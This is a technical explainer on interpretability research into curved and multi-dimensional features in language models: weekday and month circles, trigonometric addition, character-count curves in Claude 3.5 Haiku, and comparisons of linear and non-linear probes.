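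Olah argues that most of the evidence for the linear view still holds after this change. A probe for Tuesday, or a vector that steers towards Tuesday, needs only the ray through Tuesday's point on the circle. Such results, including the Othello ones, are evidence that features can be added and scaled, but they don't show whether the ray is a complete feature or one of many rays through the same curve.

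Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense, and dispute only the claim that all features are one-dimensional. They first titled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, then changed "Linear" to "One-Dimensionally Linear".

Researchers still disagree about whether a circle is a single feature. The points representing the days of the week can be described with seven directions, one per day, or with a cosine and a sine. Olah thinks continuity would favour a single feature, for instance if the model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. If nothing meaningful lies between the days, a sparse autoencoder with one entry per day may have found everything there is.

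Features being linear in Olah's sense doesn't mean that linear methods are enough to study them. Olah considered also requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity, apart from some noise, but left this open. That requirement would concern how strongly Tuesday is present, not where the activation lies on the circle of days. A circular probe is linear and finds the position, but a researcher has to suspect a circle before fitting one. Olah also suspects that models bend curves into extra dimensions to keep neighbouring values apart. If so, a researcher who sees a clean circle in the first two principal components and dismisses the rest as noise could discard part of the representation.

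A direction for each day of the week is sufficient if later layers only have to detect whether the day is, say, Tuesday. But if they add three days by moving along the circle of weekdays, a list of seven directions leaves out the structure that makes the addition work.

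## The case that some features need several dimensions: circles for days and months

Whether the days of the week are one circular feature or seven separate ones depends partly on when a feature counts as a combination of simpler parts. In 2024, Engels and colleagues proposed a way to decide this and searched two language models for features that can't be broken down this way. They then edited the circles they found to see whether the models' answers changed. Their paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

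### When a feature splits into simpler ones

Under their definition, a feature is a function f that assigns a vector of d_f numbers to every input it applies to. The feature is active on those inputs and zero on all others. Two numbers don't necessarily form a two-dimensional feature, because they may represent separate, unrelated features.

To find out, rotate the vector, shift it, and divide its coordinates into two groups, a and b:

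Rf + c = (a, b)

where R is the rotation and c the shift. The feature is reducible if some choice of R and c makes it either separable or a mixture, judging only by the inputs on which it is active.

A separable feature has independent parts, so that

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).

Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example of a separable feature. The two always occur together, but they are separate facts. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points is also separable, since the right rotation always makes its coordinates independent.

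A mixture has parts that don't occur together:

p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b).

Here δ(b) means that b is exactly zero, which is true for a share w of the inputs. For the rest, b is non-zero. The paper's example is the breed of a dog, if the model has one direction per breed. A word can mean "poodle" or "beagle" but not both, so the poodle coordinate is zero for every other breed.

Taken literally, the formula for a mixture is too easy to satisfy. A line can pass through any two of the seven points for the days, and the coordinate perpendicular to that line, suitably shifted, is zero for both. Seven exact points are therefore a mixture whatever their arrangement. For days and months, the definition is useful only as a matter of degree.

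### Measuring how nearly a feature splits

Engels and colleagues measure the degree with two numbers. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that a gives about b, and the minimum is over all rotations. If S is near zero, some rotation makes the parts almost independent. In two dimensions, they try 1,000 angles and estimate I by counting points on a 40 × 40 grid.

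The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

where the maximum is over all vectors v and numbers c. In a plane, this amounts to finding the narrow strip that holds the largest share of the points. The strip extends on each side of its centre line by ε times the points' typical (root-mean-square) distance from that line, and they set ε to 0.1. A large M suggests a mixture, so an irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

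In an idealised case where the seven days are equally common and sit exactly at the corners of a heptagon, the strip can hold only two of them, so M is 2/7, or 0.29, and S is about 1.95 bits. If each day instead has its own direction in a seven-dimensional space, M is 6/7, or 0.86, because the Monday coordinate is zero on the other six days. A round Gaussian cloud has an M of only 0.08 but an S of zero, so one index isn't enough.

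Engels and colleagues measured an M of 0.475 and an S of 0.95 bits for the weekday plane in GPT-2. The plane is well short of the ideal heptagon, which isn't surprising because real weekday data is noisy and the days are not equally common. It is still less reducible than a typical plane they measured.

The definition concerns the whole feature, but the indices were computed one plane at a time, for neighbouring pairs of principal components, and then averaged. A good score in a plane doesn't rule out a mixture in the full space, because seven separate directions projected onto a plane also give seven scattered points, and a narrow strip will usually catch only a few of them.

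### A sum of multi-dimensional features

With irreducible features as the basic units, Engels and colleagues rewrote the superposition hypothesis. Their multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis is that the activation for an input t is

x(t) = V₁f₁(t) + V₂f₂(t) + V₃f₃(t) + …

with many more features than the d dimensions of x. Each fᵢ is irreducible, has few dimensions and is active on few inputs. The matrix Vᵢ places it in its own subspace. Any two subspaces are nearly at right angles, meaning that |u·w| ≤ δ for every unit vector u in one and w in the other, where δ is small. If every feature has one dimension, this is the original hypothesis.

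The new version is stricter than the old one. A sum of one-dimensional features can describe the same activations, since a point in a plane is a sum of two vectors, but it doesn't specify which directions belong together.

Engels and colleagues also proved that there is still room for a very large number of features. If no feature has more than D dimensions, the model can fit at least

(1/D) exp(C δ² d/D²)

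of them, where C is a constant. This grows exponentially with d, but going from one dimension to two divides the exponent by four. If the bound is close to the truth, a model has a strong incentive to squeeze each feature into as few dimensions as possible. It may not be close, because their upper bound is exponentially larger.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, start from the same sum and assume, for simplicity, that the subspaces are exactly at right angles.

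### The circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping sparse autoencoder dictionary entries that point in similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and examining the principal components of the result. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they divided the entries into 1,000 groups and inspected about 500 by eye. Three showed clear circles, one each for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they inspected roughly 2,000 groups and again found circles for the days and months. On the Mistral circles, "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

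They then ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 groups by the product (1 − M) × S. The days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. They had already picked out these groups by eye, so the ranking shows that the indices agree with human judgement, but not that they would have found the circles unaided. The ranks also depend on how one combines the two indices. When they scored each group by the better of its two ranks, the days and years hardly moved (8th and 12th), but the months fell to 105th. Some groups near the top, including those for the tokens "such" and "B", have no obvious interpretation as a multi-dimensional concept.

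The order of the points is stronger evidence than their scores. Neither index takes the calendar into account, and seven points can lie around a circle in 360 orders, counting clockwise and anticlockwise as the same, while twelve can lie in almost 20 million. In both models the days and months were in calendar order, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, also found the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. However, they dispute that the circle is continuous, which Engels and colleagues had inferred from phrases such as "very late on Monday".

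The circles aren't in the first two principal components, where one would normally look. For the days and months in GPT-2, they are in the second and third, and for the years in the third and fourth. The first component is the "intensity" direction mentioned earlier. The reason is probably that the entries in a group point in similar directions, so every vector rebuilt from them has a large part in common. Suppose a day at angle θ with intensity s has the coordinates

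s × (h, cos θ, sin θ),

where h is the size of the common part. If h is large, changes in intensity move the first coordinate more than a change of day moves the other two, so PCA lists intensity first. In the plane of the other two, s is the distance from the centre. This gives the cone described earlier, and a flat plot of the circle is the view along its axis. Because the tip of the cone is at zero, it meets the requirement in Olah's note for Anthropic that the whole curve shrink towards a common point as the feature weakens.

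Variation in intensity may also affect how well sparse autoencoders work. When Michaud and colleagues trained them on an artificial circle of fixed radius, the autoencoders kept improving slightly as they spread dozens of entries around it. When the radius also varied, the benefit of extra entries soon levelled off.

### Editing the day on the circle

A circle in the activations could still be irrelevant to the model's output. To test this, Engels and colleagues used prompts that require calendar arithmetic, such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". They paired each of the seven days with durations of one to seven days, which gives 49 prompts, and each of the twelve months with durations of one to twelve months, which gives 144.

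| | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do arithmetic with days and months, so a model can evidently form the circles without being able to calculate with them. The two larger models get most of these problems right, but neither can solve them when they are written as modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

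Mistral's and Llama's mistakes look quite different. Of Mistral's 19 wrong month answers, 17 are the month just before the right one, and 16 of its 18 wrong weekday answers are on problems with durations of five days or more. The near misses could come from moving slightly too little around a circle, but they could also come from counting the starting month as month one. All 20 of Llama's wrong weekday answers are Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, which looks more like a default guess.

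The causal test changes the day on the circle and leaves the prompt alone. For one layer and the weekday task, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompts and record the activation x at the token for the day. Compute the average activation x̄ and the five directions of greatest variance, which form the rows of a matrix W.
2. Fit the circular probe P described earlier, with Wx as its input.
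3. Choose a different day, number k′, and work out its point q = (cos(2πk′/7), sin(2πk′/7)).
4. Replace the activation with x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(q − PWx̄), and let the model finish its calculation.

P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, converts a change in the probe's two outputs into the smallest change in the five components that produces it. The probe's output for the new activation is therefore exactly q.

The formula for x* uses only the average activation over all prompts and two numbers that specify the new day, and leaves out the original activation x. Engels and colleagues replaced the rest of the activation with its average because a model may store the day in several places, and a leftover copy of "Monday" could interfere with the edit.

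If the edit changes Monday to Thursday in the prompt above, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. The measure of success was the model's score (logit) for the old answer minus its score for the new one, averaged over 294 edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months. A negative result means the new answer is ahead. Three other edits served as comparisons for the circle edit: replacing the whole activation with the one from a prompt about the new day, replacing only the five principal components, and replacing the activation with the average.

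In the early layers, the circle edit worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, in both models and on both tasks. Two numbers are therefore enough to capture nearly all the information about the day or month that the models use. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token, because editing the original token after that no longer changes the answer.

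Editing the circle also usually worked better than replacing the five components, even though the circle lies within them. The comparison is somewhat biased against replacing the five components, because that edit left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other trace of the old day.

Engels and colleagues repeated this test in Mistral using the plane they had found with the sparse autoencoder. At layer 8, the average difference was −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with a probe fitted to the principal components. But when they applied both layer-8 probes to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the other probe failed, giving 0.029. The autoencoder's plane may therefore be closer to what the model uses than the plane that fits one layer best.

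Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points all over the plane, at 100 angles and at distances from 0 to 2. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. If only one direction in the plane mattered, the model's answers would form parallel stripes. I think this is better evidence for a two-dimensional representation than the edits between days, but it doesn't settle whether there is one feature or seven. If later layers compare the activation with seven directions, one per day, and pick the day with the largest dot product, the plane also divides into seven wedges by angle.

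A second circle appears at the last token, where the model produces its answer. The main principal components don't show it, because the starting day and the duration account for too much of the variance. Engels and colleagues used regression to remove everything that a sum of separate effects for the starting day and the duration could explain, and a clear circle of answers remained in layer 25 of Mistral. This fits the idea that the model adds by rotating around a circle, though Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds in base 10 and then converts the sum to a day.

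### A statistical definition and few examples

The MIT thesis *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, which includes this work, calls it the "first definitive evidence" of multi-dimensional features with a causal role and a refutation of the one-dimensional hypothesis. The edits support a causal role for the circles. The refutation also requires that the circle be a single feature, and that claim depends on the definition of reducibility.

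Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. It depends on how often different values occur in text, not on how the model uses them. Elhage and colleagues, for example, found five features arranged in a pentagon in a small network. The features were one-dimensional by design, but they rarely occurred together and had to share a plane, so they would probably count as a single irreducible feature on both indices. Separate features sharing a plane would be a less natural explanation for the weekdays, because they are arranged in calendar order, but the indices don't measure order.

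Engels and colleagues also considered a causal definition of multi-dimensional representations. For a given set of prompts, they would look for the smallest subspace where replacing only that part of the activation is enough to change the model's answer. If this subspace had more than one dimension, the representation would count as multi-dimensional. They kept their statistical definition because the causal one requires a researcher to choose a task first, which would rule out searching a model for unknown features.

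The researchers inspected about 2,500 groups in two models and found only five clear circles, all of them for units of time. They don't know why they found so few. They may have failed to recognise other multi-dimensional features, their grouping method may have missed them, most such features may have more than two dimensions and so not show up in flat plots, or there may not be many.

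## The case that curves are a working part of the model: character counts and numbers

Editing the circle of weekdays changes a model's answers, so later layers evidently read the day from it. But they may not calculate on the circle. They could, for example, identify the day and then look up the answer. Researchers have been able to follow the calculation itself in two kinds of task, adding numbers and counting characters.

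### Adding by rotating

The first detailed account came from very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. They trained the networks on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The networks first memorised these pairs, and much later learned a method that works for all pairs, usually called the clock algorithm.

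The network puts each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w is a fixed step, so its activations contain cos wa and sin wa. The sum a + b then belongs at the angle wa + wb, and the coordinates of that point follow from two trigonometric identities:

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For example, 7 + 8 = 3 on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is a step of 30°. The 7 is at 210°, with coordinates (−0.87, −0.5), and the 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87). The identity for the cosine of a sum gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the identity for the sine gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is the position of 3.

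If b never changed, adding it would be a fixed rotation, which is a linear map. Because b varies, the network has to multiply activations, which it does approximately in its attention and MLP layers. It then scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c equals a + b. This score is linear in the two coordinates of the sum, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.998, so a little noise could change which scores highest. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five circles with different step sizes and added up the scores. If the five circles count equally, the highest-scoring wrong answer averages only 0.52.

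Removing these five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. This is strong evidence that the network calculates with its circles. However, the network had only one task to learn, and the numbers in that task are cyclic by definition.

### Ordinary numbers on a helix

Ordinary numbers don't wrap around, so a circle alone can't represent them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a linear map applied to nine functions, namely a itself and

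cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With a single period T, this would be an ordinary helix, which goes round as it rises. With four periods, it goes round four circles at different speeds. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out when Kantamneni and Tegmark split GPT-J's activations into waves. They chose 100 as the fourth period partly because people write numbers in base 10.

The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 100 gives the approximate size. For 37 + 25, the angles on the period-10 circle are 252° and 180°. They add up to 432°, which is the same angle as 72° and stands for a last digit of 2. On the period-100 circle, 133.2° and 90° add up to 223.2°, which stands for 62.

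To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation for that number with the helix's version of the right one. They then measured how much the logit for the right answer rose, and compared the helix with other replacements. These are the results for whichever layer gave the largest effect:

| Replacement for the activation | Rise in the logit of the right answer |
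|---|---|
| The complete activation for the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix (nine functions) | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the straight part | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The comparison with principal components is the most informative, because nine principal components capture more of the variance than any other nine dimensions can. The helix did better anyway, so it must be closer to what the model uses for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, which makes it unlikely that the helix worked only because nine functions can fit almost any data. But the helix did worse than principal components at dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

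Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the steps GPT-J uses to add a and b. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The errors fit this account. More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10, so their last digit is right.

The weakest part of the account in "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" is the middle step. The paper infers the clock algorithm from the MLPs' inputs and outputs, because its experiments did not find the multiplications that the trigonometric identities require. The helix for a + b also had less effect on the answer in Llama, and the paper suggests that Llama may use additional methods.

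GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 lie close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.997. But when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers by adding their positions along that line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, whereas GPT-J gets more than 80% right. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a small error gives the wrong number.

### Counting the characters in a line

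The most complete account of how a large language model uses a curve is the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Gurnee and colleagues. The model's task was to continue text with a fixed line width, as in old emails and source code. In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". Adding the word with its space and full stop would take ten more characters and exceed the limit, so the model should start a new line. It assigns a probability of 0.79 to doing so.

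Deciding where to break a line in fixed-width text is harder than it looks, because a model receives tokens without their character counts. It has to count the characters on the current line, work out the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

Attention heads compute most of the character count. A head reads from selected earlier tokens and copies information from them, in this case including their lengths. The five most important heads are in the first layer. Each attends to the last line break while the line is short and shifts to recent tokens as the line grows, but the heads shift at different points. One attends to the line break for about four tokens, during which its output represents a count of 5 to 20. Once it no longer attends to the line break at all, its output represents about 40, with a correction if the recent tokens are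 unusually short or long.

The output of each of these heads lies almost along a straight ray. Because different heads take over at different counts, the sum of their outputs changes direction as the line grows, tracing a curve. The five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding six more heads, which mainly refine the estimate in the second layer, raises this to 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this analysis because attention affects the count four times as much as they do.

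The result is the curve described earlier, which bends through six dimensions. In the first three it looks like a helix, and in the next three it twists in a more complicated way.

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several layers. Ten dictionary entries respond to the character count, each over its own range. The ranges overlap, and they get wider as the count increases. At most counts two entries are active, and their relative strength shows where the count lies between them. Adding up the ten entries reproduces the whole curve fairly well, with slight kinks.

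This differs from the days of the week, where one entry per day could be a complete description. Here only ten entries cover 150 character counts, and none stands for a specific count such as 42. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve similarly, whereas Michaud and colleagues' autoencoders spread dozens of entries around an artificial circle. Gurnee and colleagues consider the ten entries and the curve valid descriptions of the same thing, but prefer the curve here because it makes the next steps much simpler to describe.

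### Why the curve ripples

A straight line would need only one dimension, but it would have to fit 150 counts into a limited length. Suppose no activation can be longer than 1. Neighbouring counts are then 0.013 apart on a line from −1 to 1, and 0.042 apart on a circle of radius 1. On a closed curve with three harmonics of equal strength, which fills six dimensions, they are 0.090 apart, almost seven times as far as on the line. Adding higher harmonics makes the curve longer without making the activations longer.

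Making the line longer would do little to separate the counts. Transformers rescale activations before each computation, which largely removes their length and leaves their direction, and points far along the line all have nearly the same direction. Giving every count its own dimension would separate them all, but would use 150 dimensions.

The drawback of rippling is that the curve has to turn back on itself. As two counts get further apart, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They reproduced it by starting with 150 vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, and squeezing them into five dimensions. They describe rippled curves as optimal, meaning optimal for the pattern of similarities they started with. They don't show that training optimizes for exactly that pattern. The model's count is also approximate. Classifiers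 trained to identify the exact count were typically off by about five characters.

### From the count to the decision

The model now has to compare the character count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve at the line break. In an attention head, the current token produces a query vector and each earlier token produces a key vector. Both are linear functions of the activations, and the head attends most to the token whose key has the largest dot product with the query.

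If the count and the width were represented as plain numbers, this dot product would be their product. A count of 42 would then score higher with a width of 150 than with a width of 50, although the end of the line is much further away. On a circle, the dot product depends on the difference between the two angles and is largest when they match. A head can rotate one circle relative to the other so that the dot product is largest slightly before the end of the line.

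Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this, which they named boundary heads. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width are most similar when the two are equal, but even then the cosine similarity is only about 0.25, where 1 means the same direction. After a boundary head's transformation, the similarity is close to 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. Because the head shifts the whole curve, it works for any line width.

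A linear map can slide some curves along themselves, including curves made of harmonics, because it can rotate each harmonic by its own angle. Claude's character-count curve is close to this form. Its ripples keep the counts apart, and the form also gives them a regular structure that the model can use.

The model uses sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets, because a single head's output is similar for 5 and 17 characters left. The heads' summed outputs form a new curve, mostly in two dimensions, along which different numbers of characters left are much easier to tell apart.

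Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie on two gentle curves, almost at right angles to each other. The word fits or not depending on which number is larger, and the angle between the curves lets a flat plane separate the two cases. On real text, a linear separation in three dimensions ranked a place that needs a line break above one that doesn't 91% of the time. The model therefore compares two curves to find the space left, but makes its final decision linearly, as the linear view would predict.

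### Changing the count and fooling it

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six dimensions that contain it. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, and hardly changed elsewhere. They also changed the count in the "aluminum" example by patching in the average for a different count. Patching only the six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model started a new line. The same kind of edit worked on the two-dimensional curve for the characters left.

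Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to design what they call visual illusions. Some of the attention heads that help with counting normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of code changes they also attend to the symbol "@@", which can mark another place to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example, where it has no meaning, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted a line break.

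Most of the 180 two-character strings tested lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from 0.79. A few had a large effect, and most of these, such as ">>", "}}" and "||", also come from code. The strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more. This supports the paper's account of which tokens the heads count from, but it is weak evidence about the shape of the curve, since a model that stored the count on a straight line could make the same mistake.

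Gurnee and colleagues first tried ordinary linear probes and patching, but made little progress. The probes mixed up quantities that the model keeps separate, such as the current count and the line width.

### The curve in other models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so others can't repeat these experiments on it. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the curve in open models, using 1,000 documents with 150-character lines.

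| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best R² of a linear probe | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 (layer 11) | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 (layer 5) | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 (layer 6) | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 (layer 6) | 79% |

The models that predict line breaks well have a smooth, ordered curve. GPT-2 predicts them badly, and its curve is much less regular. Pythia-410m does far better than the largest GPT-2, so size doesn't explain the difference. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matter more. They also found sparse autoencoder entries in Llama, Gemma and GPT-2 that peak at different character counts, as in Claude.

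In the open models, the count is clearest several layers later than in Claude, and three dimensions capture about as much of the variance as six do in Claude. The difference in dimensions may come partly from the data, because Gurnee and colleagues averaged over line widths from 15 to 150, while Sinii and Balagansky used only one. In the stronger open models, the curve makes one turn in about 155 characters, which could reflect the length of the lines in the data. Sinii and Balagansky didn't intervene on the models, so their results show that the curve exists but not that the models use it.

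In a later paper, *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given number of words and found three attention heads that track how many words are left. The same heads respond near the end of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. For random strings, the current position and the target length lie on matching curves, with the same ringing as in Claude. As an intervention, the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of earlier strings with those from shorter strings, and the model then predicted that the next string would be shorter too. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Claude study, so this isn't a fully independent confirmation.

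The pattern doesn't extend to every ordered quantity. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. Curves with overlapping entries appeared when the model could compute the value from nearby tokens. When it had to combine information from many positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no clear order.

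In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar helix for character counts in Llama-3.1-8B, with 97% of the variance in three dimensions. Deleting those dimensions made the model much worse at placing line breaks, while deleting three random ones had little effect. They then fine-tuned the model either on correct line breaks or only on making the helix more regular.

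| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average error in placing a line break | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 characters | 0.69 |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 characters | 0.73 |
| Trained only on the helix | 7.3 characters | 0.93 |

Training on the helix alone almost halved the error, although the model received no feedback on its line breaks. The original model needs its helix to place line breaks, but most of the improvement must have come from changes elsewhere in the activations rather than from correcting irregularities in the helix. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9 characters. Training on line breaks also reduced the error more than training on the helix did, while hardly changing the helix.

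## Tests of linear and non-linear probes on the same activations

Linear probes can detect a strongly curved feature, as the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku show. The direct test of whether they miss anything in practice is to train a linear and a non-linear probe on the same activations and labels, then compare their scores on new data. Several well-known results in favour of non-linear probes come from slightly different comparisons, which affects how to interpret them.

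### Syntax trees in BERT

The best-known early result concerns syntax. In a dependency tree, each word attaches to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of steps between them. In "The cat chased a small mouse", "small" is one step from "mouse" and two steps from "chased". In 2019, Hewitt and Manning introduced a probe that looks for a matrix B such that

d(i, j) = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖

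matches these distances, where hᵢ is the activation for word i. Joining up the words with the shortest possible total length then gives a predicted tree.

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced d with a distance based on the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

d′(i, j) = √(2 − 2 exp(−‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² / 2σ²)),

which has the same number of parameters. They tested both versions on multilingual BERT, an early transformer, with up to 12,000 sentences per language.

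| | Correct attachments, linear | Correct attachments, RBF | Rank correlation of distances, linear | Rank correlation of distances, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4% | 61.0% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 58.0% | 62.8% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9% | 63.1% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6% | 71.9% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tamil | 48.5% | 57.0% | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9% | 61.7% | 0.68 | 0.68 |

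The RBF probe attached more words correctly than the linear probe in all six languages. A polynomial kernel helped only in English and Tamil, and a sigmoid kernel never helped. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly, and suggested that the RBF kernel works well because it resembles BERT's attention mechanism. Pal and Pawar (2024) simplified the design in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* and also found the RBF probe more effective than the linear one.

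But the scores don't support the conclusion about non-linear encoding. d′ increases with d, so with the same matrix B both formulas put all pairs of words in the same order. The predicted tree and the rank correlation depend only on that order, so a linear probe that used the RBF probe's matrix would get exactly the same scores.

The kernel changed the training target. Because d′ can never exceed √2, the RBF probe can match a distance of 1 but gains almost nothing from distinguishing a distance of 5 from one of 9. It therefore concentrates on nearby words, as White and colleagues point out. This helps with attachments, which concern only words one step apart. But the rank correlation covers all distances, and it fell in three of the six languages.

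### Reading numbers exactly

Changing the target can matter even more when the probe has to recover an exact number. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) studied the embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. An embedding is the vector a model looks up for a token before the first layer. Each of these integers is a single token in these models, so each has exactly one embedding.

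This rules out an ordinary classifier with a separate output for every number. If 42 is in the test set, the classifier never has an example from which to learn the weights for 42. Kadlčík and colleagues compared four probes that avoid the problem:

- a linear regression, a·x + b, rounded to the nearest integer
- the exponential version, exp(a·x + b) − 1, also rounded
- a classifier that builds the weights for each number from sines and cosines of that number
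- a classifier that builds them from the number's binary digits

The sinusoidal probe gives each number n the score sₙ·(Wx), where sₙ is a learned mixture of waves evaluated at n. The mixture can be learned from the other numbers and then evaluated at 42 to get the weights for 42. This probe was more accurate than the other three and nearly perfect for most models. In Llama 3 1B, it got only 0, 4, 977 and 999 wrong. Its accuracy fell to zero when Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the embeddings or replaced them with random vectors.

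The sinusoidal probe is a *linear* classifier, because each score is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Its advantage comes from weights that suit the helix-like arrangement of numbers described earlier. The test also puts regression at a disadvantage. For numbers from 0 to 999, a regression with an R² of 0.99 is typically off by about 29, so it would rarely round to the right integer. Reducing the typical error to 0.5 would require an R² of about 0.999997.

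Making the probe non-linear without changing its target seems to help much less. According to Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Zhu and colleagues had earlier found that non-linear probes fit numbers no better than linear ones. Štefánik and colleagues extended the sinusoidal approach from embeddings to every layer of six models, using sentences about times, sums, medicine and cooking. Accuracy on numbers absent from the probes' training data was above 90% in most cases, and most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on artificial maths prompts, but probes trained on those prompts didn't work on ordinary sentences.

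A sinusoidal probe can also miss how a model represents numbers. OLMo 2 32B gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, but its number embeddings show little wave structure and the probe reads them poorly, so the model must represent the numbers in some other way. Where wave structure is present, it seems to matter for arithmetic. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of the four numbers that the probe misread in Llama 3 1B until the probe read them correctly, and the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

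### Answers that the model's own readout can't find

Another way to look for information that probes miss is to start from cases where steering works. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors for 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, on six versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. A function vector is the average activation for prompts that include worked examples of a task, minus the average for prompts without examples. Adding it to an activation can make the model perform the task.

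To check whether the answer was already in the activations, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to an earlier layer. It counted as successful if the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens more than 10% of the time. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens failed at every layer. Nadaf then trained a neural network with one hidden layer on the activations, and it could read five of the ten:

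| Model and task | Logit lens | Neural network | Lead over a network trained on shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct, first letter | 8% | 91% | 57 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, first letter | 5% | 49% | 18 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, broader category of a word | 2% | 44% | 26 points |
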